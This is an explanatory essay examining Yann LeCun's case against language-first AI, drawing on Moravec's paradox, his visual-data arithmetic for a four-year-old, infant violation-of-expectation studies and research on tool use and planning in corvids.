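# Animal and Infant Intelligence, Moravec's Paradox and the Case Against Language-First AI

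## What the argument says

Cats, crows, apes and human infants can't talk, but they cope well with objects, and some of them appear to plan. Computer programs that write fluent prose and pass law exams have been poor at picking up a cup. Several researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, conclude from this contrast that the artificial intelligence industry should have started with the physical world instead of language. They think its present systems are therefore a long way from general intelligence, meaning the ability to match people at almost any task.

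LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, and spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta. He then left to build what he calls the alternative, with about a billion dollars from investors, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the argument.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult performance on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, while a one-year-old's perception and movement are difficult or impossible to give them. He offered an evolutionary explanation for this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox. LeCun (2025) drew a similar contrast in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a talk at New York University. He granted that AI systems pass the bar exam and prove theorems, then asked where his domestic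 robot was. He said that any house cat plans complex actions, and that any ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without first learning how. He sums up the paradox as "easy for humans" meaning difficult for AI and vice versa. That claim is broader than Moravec's, and it has many exceptions, such as adding two small numbers, which is easy for both.

### Language models and world models

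A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on answers that people have rated or on programs that a computer can check, and most current models also take in images. Language-first AI is the approach of building general ability mainly by predicting text, then adding vision and action.

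A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe it as a step from one state to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the system's summary of the situation, a is an action it might take, and f is the model. To plan, the system uses f to predict where several possible sequences of actions would lead, scores each predicted end state by its distance from the goal, and carries out the best sequence. The summary can leave out most of the scene, such as the pattern of the carpet, which isn't needed to predict that a cup will fall when the hand opens.

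In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky with some impatience that AI has used world models since the 1950s. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun likewise traces the same planning procedure to the rocket trajectories of the 1960s. Engineers wrote those early models by hand. LeCun thinks the field still lacks a machine that learns f from its own senses, and his research models are attempts to build one.

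### The premises and the three claims

LeCun argues in talks and interviews, so the steps rarely appear in order. Laid out, they come to something like this:

1. Animals and infants plan, and understand objects, without language.
2. People, too, get most of their knowledge of the world from watching and acting.
3. Text is too thin a record of the physical world for a network to learn a good world model by predicting it, so a fluent answer is no sign that such a model lies behind it.
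4. Today's machines bear this out, since they pass exams and yet no robot matches a house cat or does a ten-year-old's chores when first asked.
5. General intelligence rests on the abilities that people share with other animals, so a machine has to acquire those first.
6. Language-first AI is therefore the wrong route, and today's systems are far from general intelligence.

Premise 1, the independence claim, is that planning and physical understanding can exist without language. Premises 3 and 4 together make the insufficiency claim, that fluency in language neither produces planning and physical understanding nor proves they are present. Premise 5, the order claim, is that a machine must have animal-level abilities before it can reach general intelligence. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and in debate people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

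A cat that wants to get onto a high shelf looks up, avoids the nearest spot because a vase stands there, and jumps onto a chair and then to the shelf. If the cat is planning, meaning that it weighs imagined outcomes rather than repeating a route that worked last week, then the independence claim is true, because one planner without language is enough to establish it.

The cat does not support the insufficiency claim. It shows that planning does not require language, but an animal without language cannot show whether a system could learn to plan from language. Similarly, someone who learned chess by watching proves that people can learn it without books, but not whether a book can teach it. Support for the insufficiency claim would have to come from a system that is fluent but cannot plan. The cat also provides little support for the order claim. Evolution produced animals that could jump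 onto shelves long before it produced any that used language, but engineers do not have to follow the same sequence, just as they did not have to build a mechanical horse before a car.

LeCun also argues from human experience that thought is independent of language. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked his host to imagine a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees, which people do without any inner monologue. He added that bilingual speakers work out a mathematical point in much the same way whichever language they will express it in. Both examples rely on introspection, so they are suggestive at best, but unlike his examples about cats, they concern minds that have language.

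The insufficiency claim combines two claims. The first, that fluency does not prove physical understanding, is much easier to defend, because one fluent system that fails at simple physical tasks is enough to show it. The second is that training on language cannot produce such understanding, and showing that requires ruling out more text, better training and whatever else developers add. LeCun's most quotable lines are about training on text alone, which no longer describes most current models. He anticipated this objection in 2024, when he told Fridman that models combining vision and language were "basically hacks" because they used language as a crutch for weak vision.

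LeCun uses a trip from New York to Paris to show which parts of planning he thinks language can't capture. A traveller splits the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then splits the first part into reaching the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to the muscle commands for standing up from a chair. LeCun accepts that a language model can supply the upper levels of this plan, at least for journeys that resemble its training data, but denies that it can supply the lowest ones, because nobody can put into words how to stand up. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he credits many animals with planning down to the lowest level. His claim about language models is narrower and more plausible than "language models can't plan", and it leaves open whether a separate component, or training on robot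 movements, could supply the lower levels.

LeCun makes the order claim most clearly in the same podcast. Fridman asked whether one could train on video and text together. LeCun replied that one eventually could, and that the combination would be "a winner", but that anyone who does it too early will be tempted to cheat, and machines should learn how the world works first. Taken literally, this is advice about research strategy, because the concern is that language can hide a vision system's weakness from the people building it. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that no machine could reach general intelligence by learning in a different order. LeCun also allowed that the grounding he thinks essential need not be physical and might come from a simulated world.

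### LeCun's statements, 2024 to 2026

LeCun's core argument has hardly changed in three years, but the list of things he says language models cannot do has become shorter. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington in January 2024, LeCun (2024) said they were no good for reasoning, planning and mathematics, among other things. He also offered a short proof that they were "doomed". Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than one time in a hundred.

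The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, which LeCun stated explicitly on his 2025 slide. That assumption fails when a model goes back and corrects an error, or when a task has many acceptable answers.

In February 2025, in the talk that prompted Russell's remark, he told a Paris audience that AI could not yet reproduce the intelligence of a cat or even a rat. That May he told an interviewer that scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes this remark. In his New York talk that September, he listed theorem proving among the things machines can do, though he had earlier listed it among their failures. He also changed his example of the ten-year-old. In January 2024 he had said the child could *learn* to clear the table in minutes, but now he said the child could do it without learning.

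LeCun conceded more in some of his 2026 statements than in others. In *Learning Abstractions*, he and Manyika discuss what a "pure" language model lacks, and LeCun accepts that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are doing a primitive kind of search. He also says that current AI does not come close to animals, "at least" in physical understanding and planning. He was blunter on 1 April, when, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called the systems "completely helpless" in the physical world and said that almost none of those now acting as agents can predict the results of their actions.

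LeCun made his largest concession in June, in *AI for the Real World*, when he told Gamble, whose firm is an investor in his company, that language models do work for coding and mathematics. He said this is because reasoning in those fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. The concession is hard to reconcile with the 2024 proof, since (1 − e)ⁿ is supposed to rule out outputs such as long programs, and the formula has no exception for symbols. It does not affect his claim about the physical world, which he repeated in Seoul on 12 October, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), relaying the *Korea Herald*. He said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not. As evidence he cited the lack of robots that do a task without training for it, and of cars that drive themselves anywhere without a human, although a teenager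 learns to drive in a few hours.

### The four-year-old calculation

Premise 3 needs some reason to think that text is thin, and LeCun's favourite is a piece of arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends its signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and LeCun puts the traffic at about one byte per second per fibre. So:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

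For the language model he takes 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The two totals are about the same size, with the child slightly ahead. (He adds that a person would need 450,000 years to read the text. At his stated pace of 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day it is nearer 300,000. The higher figure comes from counting every token as a word.)

In early 2024 he was telling audiences that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model, a much larger gap than in his other estimate. The two estimates differ in two of their inputs.

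| | Early 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 0.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Rate per nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| Child's visual data by age four | about 11.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes | about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data compared with the model's | roughly 50 times as much | about 1.3 times as much |

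Most of the drop comes from the nerve fibres, whose estimated rate LeCun cut by a factor of ten, and the rest from the growth of the training text. At Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) still said that a child overtakes a language model within 300 hours. On the newer figures it takes about 12,500 hours, past the third birthday. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, gives another version, in which the whole optic nerve carries one megabyte per second. That puts the child at about half of 10¹⁴ bytes, behind the model. LeCun drew the same conclusion from all of these figures, despite a fortyfold change in his main piece of evidence, so the conclusion probably did not depend very heavily on that evidence.

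By this arithmetic, children take in a lot of raw data, which answers the common objection that they learn from very little and machines must therefore be hopelessly inefficient. But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Fridman raised this with LeCun, pointing out that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of video. LeCun agreed, but replied that redundancy is an advantage because a network that learns by prediction needs data whose parts predict one another, and video has much more of this redundancy than text.

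This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The claim is now about the structure of visual data, so the total of 10¹⁴ bytes is no longer relevant. Some redundant data also teaches more than other redundant data. Seeing a chair from many angles teaches a child something about solid objects. Looking at the same bedroom wall again teaches almost nothing, as a commenter observed in the forum thread *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, and small children spend a good deal of time looking at such familiar scenes.

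*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses gather at least a billion bits per second, while the information throughput of a person's behaviour is about ten bits per second. The total for a child can therefore vary by a factor of a hundred million depending on where it is measured, and LeCun's figure is taken at one point between the sense organs and the child's actions. At ten bits per second, 16,000 hours comes to about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the text in LeCun's comparison. This is not an estimate of what a child learns, since people may absorb much that never shows in their behaviour.

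Counted in words instead of bytes, the child's data is far smaller than the language model's. A child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day would hear 105 million words by the age of four, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, which calls even that a ludicrous overestimate. The language model in LeCun's 2025 comparison gets nearly 200,000 times as many. Something other than the quantity of words must be helping the child learn to talk. Sight and touch may help, and so may whatever is already in the human brain at birth, which the byte count leaves out.

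Children born blind are the hardest case for the calculation. They receive practically none of the 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they grow up to talk, reason and find their way about. LeCun's answer in Paris, which Brodsky quotes, was that for blind children "it's touch". This defends the general idea that a mind needs some contact with the world, but not the number, which he derived from the optic nerve. Touch would need separate estimates for the skin and the muscles. Blind children also learn a great deal through language, from what other people tell them.

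## What infants know about objects before they speak

Any child old enough to answer questions has already learned a lot from what people say. Evidence for the independence claim therefore has to come from the first year of life, when infants can't say what they expect and can't do much with their hands.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget judged what infants knew about objects by watching what they reached for. He covered toys with cloths and saw that infants younger than eight or nine months did not try to get them back, although they could lift a cloth and could grasp a toy. He concluded that, for a young infant, an object that goes out of sight stops existing. But to get the toy back, an infant has to lift the cloth solely as a means of reaching the toy, and Piaget himself had found that infants only begin to combine actions this way at about nine months. A younger infant might know where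 the toy is but not how to get it.

### The rotating screen

The violation-of-expectation method avoids this problem because infants only have to look. Researchers compare how long infants look at a possible event and at an impossible one, on the assumption that surprising things hold their attention. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) introduced the method in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, testing 21 infants with an average age of five months and twelve days.

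The experimenters first habituated the infants, showing them the same event repeatedly until they lost interest. Each infant watched a wooden screen swing up from the floor like a drawbridge, continue through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and then swing back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes. The trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half that of the first three, which took about seven trials.

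Then the experimenters placed a yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped where it met the box at 120 degrees, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone, and then swung back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second screen produced the illusion. Observers, who could not see the events, watched through peepholes and timed how long the infants looked.

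The infants had just grown bored with the full swing, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing (p = 0.0004), which the box should have blocked. To find that surprising, an infant has to remember that the box is there and expect one solid object to stop another.

To check whether infants simply like big movements, the experimenters tested 22 more infants with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing, and found no overall preference for the full swing. The control was imperfect, because infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. She found the effect in infants of four and a half months, but at three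 and a half months only in those who habituated quickly.

### What infants expect, and at what age

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three experimenters, later studied which physical rules infants apply to things they can't see. In one of her 1992 experiments, four-month-olds repeatedly watched an object fall behind a screen to the floor of a small stage. The experimenters then fixed a solid shelf above the floor, dropped the object again and removed the screen. Infants looked longer when the object lay on the floor under the shelf, where it had landed every time before, than when it lay on the shelf. Infants of two and a half months reacted similarly to an object that moved sideways.

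According to Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, infants' early reasoning about objects follows continuity, meaning that objects move along unbroken paths, and solidity, meaning that two objects can't occupy the same place, but not gravity or inertia. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found the same split with hidden moving objects. Infants of six and ten months expected a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of four and six months did not expect the motion to continue smoothly.

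Renée Baillargeon, who led the rotating-screen study, has worked out a timetable with her colleagues over several decades. The entries below come from *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, a 2024 review by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon.

| Age | Event that infants looked at for longer | Expectation it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ months | An object seems to roll through an obstacle behind a screen | Solid things block one another |
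| 4½ months | A hand lets go of a box in midair and the box stays there | Unsupported things fall |
| 5½ months | A tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a high window and never shows in the window | A hidden object keeps its height |
| 6½ months | A ball turns out to be inside a container half its width | Wide things don't fit into narrow containers |
| 11 months | A small cylinder knocks a wheeled toy farther than a medium one did | Bigger things push harder |

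Infants seem to learn which features matter for one kind of event at a time, rather than learning a principle once and applying it everywhere. At a very young age, they notice when an object passes through a barrier, but only later do they notice when a tall object disappears inside a short container, although both events break the same rule.

The entry for support doesn't fit easily with Spelke's finding about gravity. The two groups of infants differ in age by a few weeks, and the tasks also differ, since a box released in plain view is easier to reason about than an object falling behind a screen. The effect disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box, so the infants weren't just reacting to a box in an odd place.

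The containment experiments show how delicate this kind of test is. Infants of six and a half months failed the test in the table when they had first watched the ball go into a wide, short container four times. Baillargeon argues that the repetition led them to assume the ball would always fit. This explanation is plausible, and infants passed when the experimenters tested it by changing those first trials. But if researchers can blame a failure on the procedure, they should be equally suspicious of the procedure when infants succeed.

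By the end of the first year, surprise affects how infants learn and explore, as well as how they look. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 110 eleven-month-olds either an event that broke a physical rule or a nearly identical one that didn't. The infants learned new facts about an object more effectively after it had broken a rule, and they explored it more. They also explored it in ways that suited the rule it had broken. Smithsonian Magazine describes infants banging a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, and picking up and dropping one that had seemed to roll across a gap without falling.

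This is harder to explain by visual interest alone, since an infant who just found the car eye-catching would have no reason to choose between banging and dropping it. Infants also lose interest in an impossible event once they have an explanation for it. In the rabbit experiment, infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, did not look longer when no rabbit appeared in the window.

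### Inborn or learned

Spelke explains these results with the theory of core knowledge. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that people are born with a small number of separate systems, for objects, agents, number and space, on which children build later skills and beliefs. They reject both a single general-purpose learning system and a great many specialised ones. The object system contains three principles: cohesion (an object holds together as it moves), continuity, and contact (objects affect each other's motion only by touching). Spelke makes the case at book length in *What Babies Know* (2022).

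The theory predicts that the core principles appear very early and last for life, while other physical knowledge, perhaps including the fact that unsupported things fall, comes from experience. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) hold a related view, that a few inborn concepts and principles give infants a shallow framework for making sense of events.

In opposing accounts, infants learn the principles too. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* has infants acquiring the ability to keep a hidden object in mind at around five months, which conflicts with the results at three and a half months. Learning could also start earlier than people tend to assume. At the rate LeCun uses for his four-year-old, a baby of two and a half months has been awake for about 800 hours. That is probably too many for so young a baby, but even half as many would offer plenty of chances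 to see one thing pass behind another. Neural networks can learn some of these expectations from data, although the network in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) learned three rules about hidden objects at roughly the same time, whereas infants learn them in sequence.

Infant experiments can't settle whether this knowledge is inborn or learned early, because researchers can't control everything a baby sees. They can do so with chicks. Chicks see and walk soon after hatching, and they follow the first conspicuous object they meet as if it were their mother, a process called imprinting. Experimenters can then test a chick with an object it badly wants to find. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on such species, argues for studying them because the infant results fit early learning and inborn knowledge equally well.

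Two-day-old chicks pass some tests of the kind Piaget used. *Thinking chickens* reports that after imprinting on a red ball, they can choose the screen that hides it. Newly hatched chicks also distinguish objects that a screen could hide from objects that it couldn't, according to the summary in *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays*. They are less good at working out where a ball has stopped from the direction it was moving when it disappeared.

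Whatever a chick has at hatching, it still needs to see suitable things before it can recognise an object reliably. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, experimenters raised each chick in a chamber with a single virtual object and recorded its behaviour around the clock for up to two weeks. The chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

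The chick results show that a brain can have some expectations about hidden objects with almost no visual experience, which removes the main reason for thinking core knowledge impossible. They don't show that human infants are born with the same expectations. A chick has to follow its mother within days, whereas a human infant is carried for months and has time to learn. It is also unclear how firmly people hold the core principles later on. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that adults and children aged four to six will set aside solidity, continuity or contact after seeing a few counterexamples on a computer. But they also know that objects on a screen don't have to obey these principles, so they may not set them aside as easily for real objects.

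Whether infants are born with their expectations about objects or learn them matters more to premise 2 of LeCun's argument than to premise 1. An inborn expectation about solid objects is as independent of language as a learned one. But if evolution supplied part of what a four-year-old knows, the child did not learn it all from watching, and a machine given the same 10¹⁴ bytes would start at a disadvantage.

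### What a long look means

In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith asked whether his colleagues were reading too much into a few seconds of infants' looking. He and other sceptics suspected that infants were reacting to how the displays looked, or how new they were, without considering what was physically possible.

Bored infants prefer something new, but infants who haven't finished taking in an event may prefer more of the same. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) applied this idea to the rotating screen in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. In the original study, the impossible event contained the familiar full swing, so a preference for the familiar could by itself explain why infants looked at it longer. Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed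 to pass through a block. They then showed every infant all three, plus a short swing with no block, and concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity explained the looking times.

The 1985 control is partial evidence against the familiarity explanation, since those infants had also habituated to the full swing and showed no overall preference for it. The experiment with the box in midair is stronger evidence, because the infants saw only test events, with no habituation beforehand, so neither event was more familiar than the other. Bogartz and his colleagues may be right about the rotating screen, but their explanation may not account for the other results.

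The meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested the novelty explanation more generally by combining 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about two seconds, or roughly 25%, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The difference was small, at 0.29 standard deviations, and an individual infant's looking time reveals very little. One statistical check found signs that unsuccessful studies were missing, while another did not. Correcting for missing studies reduced the difference to 0.17 or 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the method.

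Each study also measured how much infants' looking recovered when they saw a new but possible event. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to these new events, but no more strongly to impossible ones. If the reaction to an impossible event were only a reaction to novelty, these infants should have reacted more strongly to both.

This is good evidence that looking times reflect more than noise or novelty, but it doesn't confirm every classic experiment. The 33 papers that Kunin and her colleagues included don't cover the rotating-screen study or Spelke's 1992 experiments. Many of the included studies are also about agents and their goals rather than objects, although the effect was of similar size for both.

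Newer work gives more reason for caution. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* measured the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months, on the theory that surprise widens them, and found no clear reaction. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a much larger project in which many laboratories followed one plan, failed to confirm a well-known finding that infants prefer a puppet-like character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way. That project measured social preferences by what infants chose, so its result isn't direct evidence against expectations about solid objects. But it shows that a celebrated result from small studies of infants can fail on a larger scale, and the classic object experiments need a similar test. *ManyBabies 5*, a plan for a large study of infants' preferences for new and familiar things, concedes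 that researchers still poorly understand what drives those preferences.

### The brains of very young infants

Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, object on different grounds. Psychologists infer an infant's thoughts from its movements, including eye movements. In adults, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, helps control these movements. Blumberg and Adolph argue that it doesn't begin to do so in infants until between about three and six months of age, and that until then the brainstem, an older structure below the cortex, controls them.

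Much of the evidence that the motor cortex develops late comes from animals. In rats, stimulating it produces no movement until about 25 days after birth. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation produces movement at only 5% of the sites tested, against about 67% a month later. Human infants can't undergo such experiments, but some have strokes around the time of birth. A similar stroke may paralyse an adult at once, while the infant usually shows no disability for at least six months. So either a young infant's looking is an unreliable guide to what it knows, or the knowledge lies outside the cortex and is not an early version of the adult's.

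Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that adult thinking also depends on loops between the cortex and the structures below it. They think the balance could shift gradually towards the cortex during the first year, with no break between infant and adult minds. Blumberg and Adolph, in *Infant action and cognition* (2023), answer that this gradual shift is itself conjecture. They also admit that no one, in any species, has done the stimulation studies that would show when the cortex takes control of the eyes.

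The objection is serious for claims about newborns and infants of two or three months, and so for the strongest versions of core knowledge. It has little force against evidence from older infants, such as an eleven-month-old banging a toy car. It also matters less to the independence claim than to Spelke's account, because an expectation about solid objects in the brainstem would still exist without language.

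### Toddlers who look in the wrong place

The results hardest to reconcile with the infant findings come from older children. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned the shelf experiment into a search task. Two-year-olds saw a ball fall behind a screen to the stage floor three times. The experimenter then added a shelf, with one cup on it and another underneath, and dropped the ball behind the screen again. Only 12 of 30 children looked in the upper cup. When they simply had to guess, 25 of 30 picked that cup, so lack of interest in it does not explain the result. At two and a half, 14 of 15 children searched correctly.

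Four-month-olds seem to know something that two-year-olds can't use. Two-year-olds fail partly because they go back to where they last saw the ball. But even in a version where they hadn't watched the toy land anywhere beforehand, they were right 45% of the time, no better than chance. In another group's similar experiment, with four doors and a visible barrier, children did not succeed reliably until they were three.

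Hood and his colleagues doubt that errors in the looking-time studies, or more sensitive statistics, could explain the whole gap between looking and searching. They think it more likely that searching needs a stronger or different kind of representation. They also describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched an object shoot off a cliff. The children said that a fall straight down looked silly, but when they had to predict where the object would land, they chose the spot straight below.

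Looking times mostly measure whether an infant recognises a wrong outcome, which is easier than predicting the right one. Planning with a world model requires prediction. An infant who stares at a ball that seems to have fallen through a shelf has shown some sensitivity to solidity, but not an ability to use it when choosing what to do. The same caution applies when researchers give the test to machines, as in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026).

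### Understanding without speech

Infants hear speech from birth, and brain imaging finds organised responses to it in the first six months. By eleven months most of them recognise some words. It is hard to believe that speech shapes the youngest infants' ideas about objects, because an infant would have to understand sentences about screens and boxes before it could learn anything from them about solidity. Chicks, which have no language to learn, also have the simplest expectations about hidden objects, so language is not needed to explain at least those.

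Infants also appear to understand something about objects before they can handle them. They first touch what they reach for at about three months, guided by the feel of the arm, and sight begins to guide the reach about two months later. Grasping comes later still. Yet infants of two and a half months already react when one object seems to pass through another. If those early results hold up, the expectation that objects can't pass through each other doesn't come from skill with the hands, and a robot's clumsiness is weak evidence that it doesn't understand what it is trying to pick up.

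The evidence supports half of the independence claim. Infants have some physical understanding before they can speak, and probably without any help from language. The evidence for planning is weaker. A nine-month-old who pulls away a cloth to get a toy is carrying out a plan of only two steps, and may have learned by trial and error that pulling cloths away tends to produce toys.

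## Tool use and planning in crows and ravens

Infants offer little evidence of planning without language, so the planning half of the independence claim depends mostly on animals. Researchers have tested corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, more than most other animals. Many of the results are striking, but critics have proposed simpler explanations for most of them, and some of these are good.

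A bird that builds a nest before it lays eggs is preparing for the future, but it may have no idea what is coming. A strict criterion for planning is therefore that an animal acts now for a need it doesn't yet feel. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf has defended the hypothesis that only humans do this. The "spoon test", a common test for planning, is named after an Estonian story retold in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*. In the story, a girl dreams of a pudding that she can't eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she puts a spoon under her pillow. To pass the test, an animal has to take a tool from one place because it will need it later in another.

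Western scrub-jays come closest to meeting the strict criterion. In an experiment described in *Time in mind*, eight jays learned that one room offered breakfast and another did not. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food they could hide. The jays hid about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other, although they weren't hungry at the time. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the result did not replicate in Canada jays. Jays also hide food in the wild, so they may have evolved a mechanism that works only for that task. Tests of tool use and bartering avoid this problem in species that do neither in the wild.

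Causal understanding needs a different test, in which the surface cues change and the animal must still succeed. A crow that has learned to raise the water in a tube by dropping in grey stones should also choose a sinking object of another colour and reject a floating object that looks like a stone.

### Betty's hook

New Caledonian crows make stick tools in the wild. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) tested whether captive crows would choose a hooked wire or a straight one to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, after her mate had flown off with the hooked wire, a crow named Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did it again in nine of ten valid trials, according to Scientific American's *Crafty Crow Rivals Primates in Toolmaking*. Most children can't solve the same problem until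 they are about eight, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*.

Other New Caledonian crows also use Betty's bending technique. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and that ten of the birds bent the stems. One of their methods was to wedge the stick in a hole and pull it sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been following a routine that was natural to her rather than inventing the technique.

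Rutz and colleagues point out that a simple control task, in which the wire did not need bending, would have revealed more about what Betty understood, though they don't claim that she understood nothing. In later experiments with aluminium strips, Betty unbent the strip on four of the five trials that required it, according to *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006). A blind habit of bending can't explain that, although wild crows also adjust their tools as they work. Rooks are now the better case for invention, because captive rooks have made hooks from wire and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food.

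Newer work also suggests that corvid tool use depends on a mixture of inheritance, practice and opportunity. New Caledonian crows in some regions cut tapered tools from pandanus leaves, but *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that captive adults without experience of these tools don't make them, even if they are good with sticks. Carrion crows don't naturally use tools, but *Stick dexterity in carrion crows* (Sugasawa, 2025) describes three that learned to rake out food with a stick, improving gradually over as many as 2,000 trials. By contrast, *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin, 2025) reports that Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo picked up a hooked stick and used it to get food out of containers without any training for the task.

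### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) gave New Caledonian crows six versions of this problem, with meat floating out of reach in a tube. They had first trained the birds to drop stones down a dry tube. Four to six crows took part in each version, with 20 trials per bird.

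| Options | Better option | Share of choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Water-filled or sand-filled tube | Water | 76.3% |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | 88.0% |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | 89.0% |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | Narrow | 39.3% |
| Narrow tube with low water or wide tube with high water | Wide | 86.8% |
| Two outer tubes, one secretly connected to the tube with the meat | Connected | 48.9% |

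The crows failed two versions. In one, each block raised the water by 8 millimetres in the narrow tube and only 2 in the wide one, yet the birds showed no preference in their first drops. (The 39.3% is low partly because a crow that started with the wide tube needed more blocks.) In the last version, the U-tube, the meat floated in a middle tube too thin for stones. Dropping stones into one of the outer tubes raised the meat, because a pipe hidden under the table connected that tube to the middle one. The crows never learned which tube worked, though most eight-year-olds can.

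Jelbert and colleagues conclude that crows have a sophisticated but incomplete understanding of displacement. They suggest that this understanding may have caused the failure on the U-tube, because the birds could see no reason for a stone in one tube to raise the water in another. They also allow that the birds may have had trouble watching two places at once. The first explanation is hard to test if successes and failures both count as signs of causal understanding. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, altered the set-up and found that crows could solve a U-tube task and tell tubes of different volumes apart.

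*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) cites two analyses, one co-written by Lind, that attribute birds' success in these tasks to trial and error. That explanation fits the test with unequal water levels, in which every crow dropped at least three blocks into the useless tube on its first trial and then learned to avoid it. It fits the test with solid and hollow objects less well, since no crow chose a hollow object on its first trial, but crows may simply prefer some objects to others. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that such preferences affect the choices of New Caledonian crows but not those of children.

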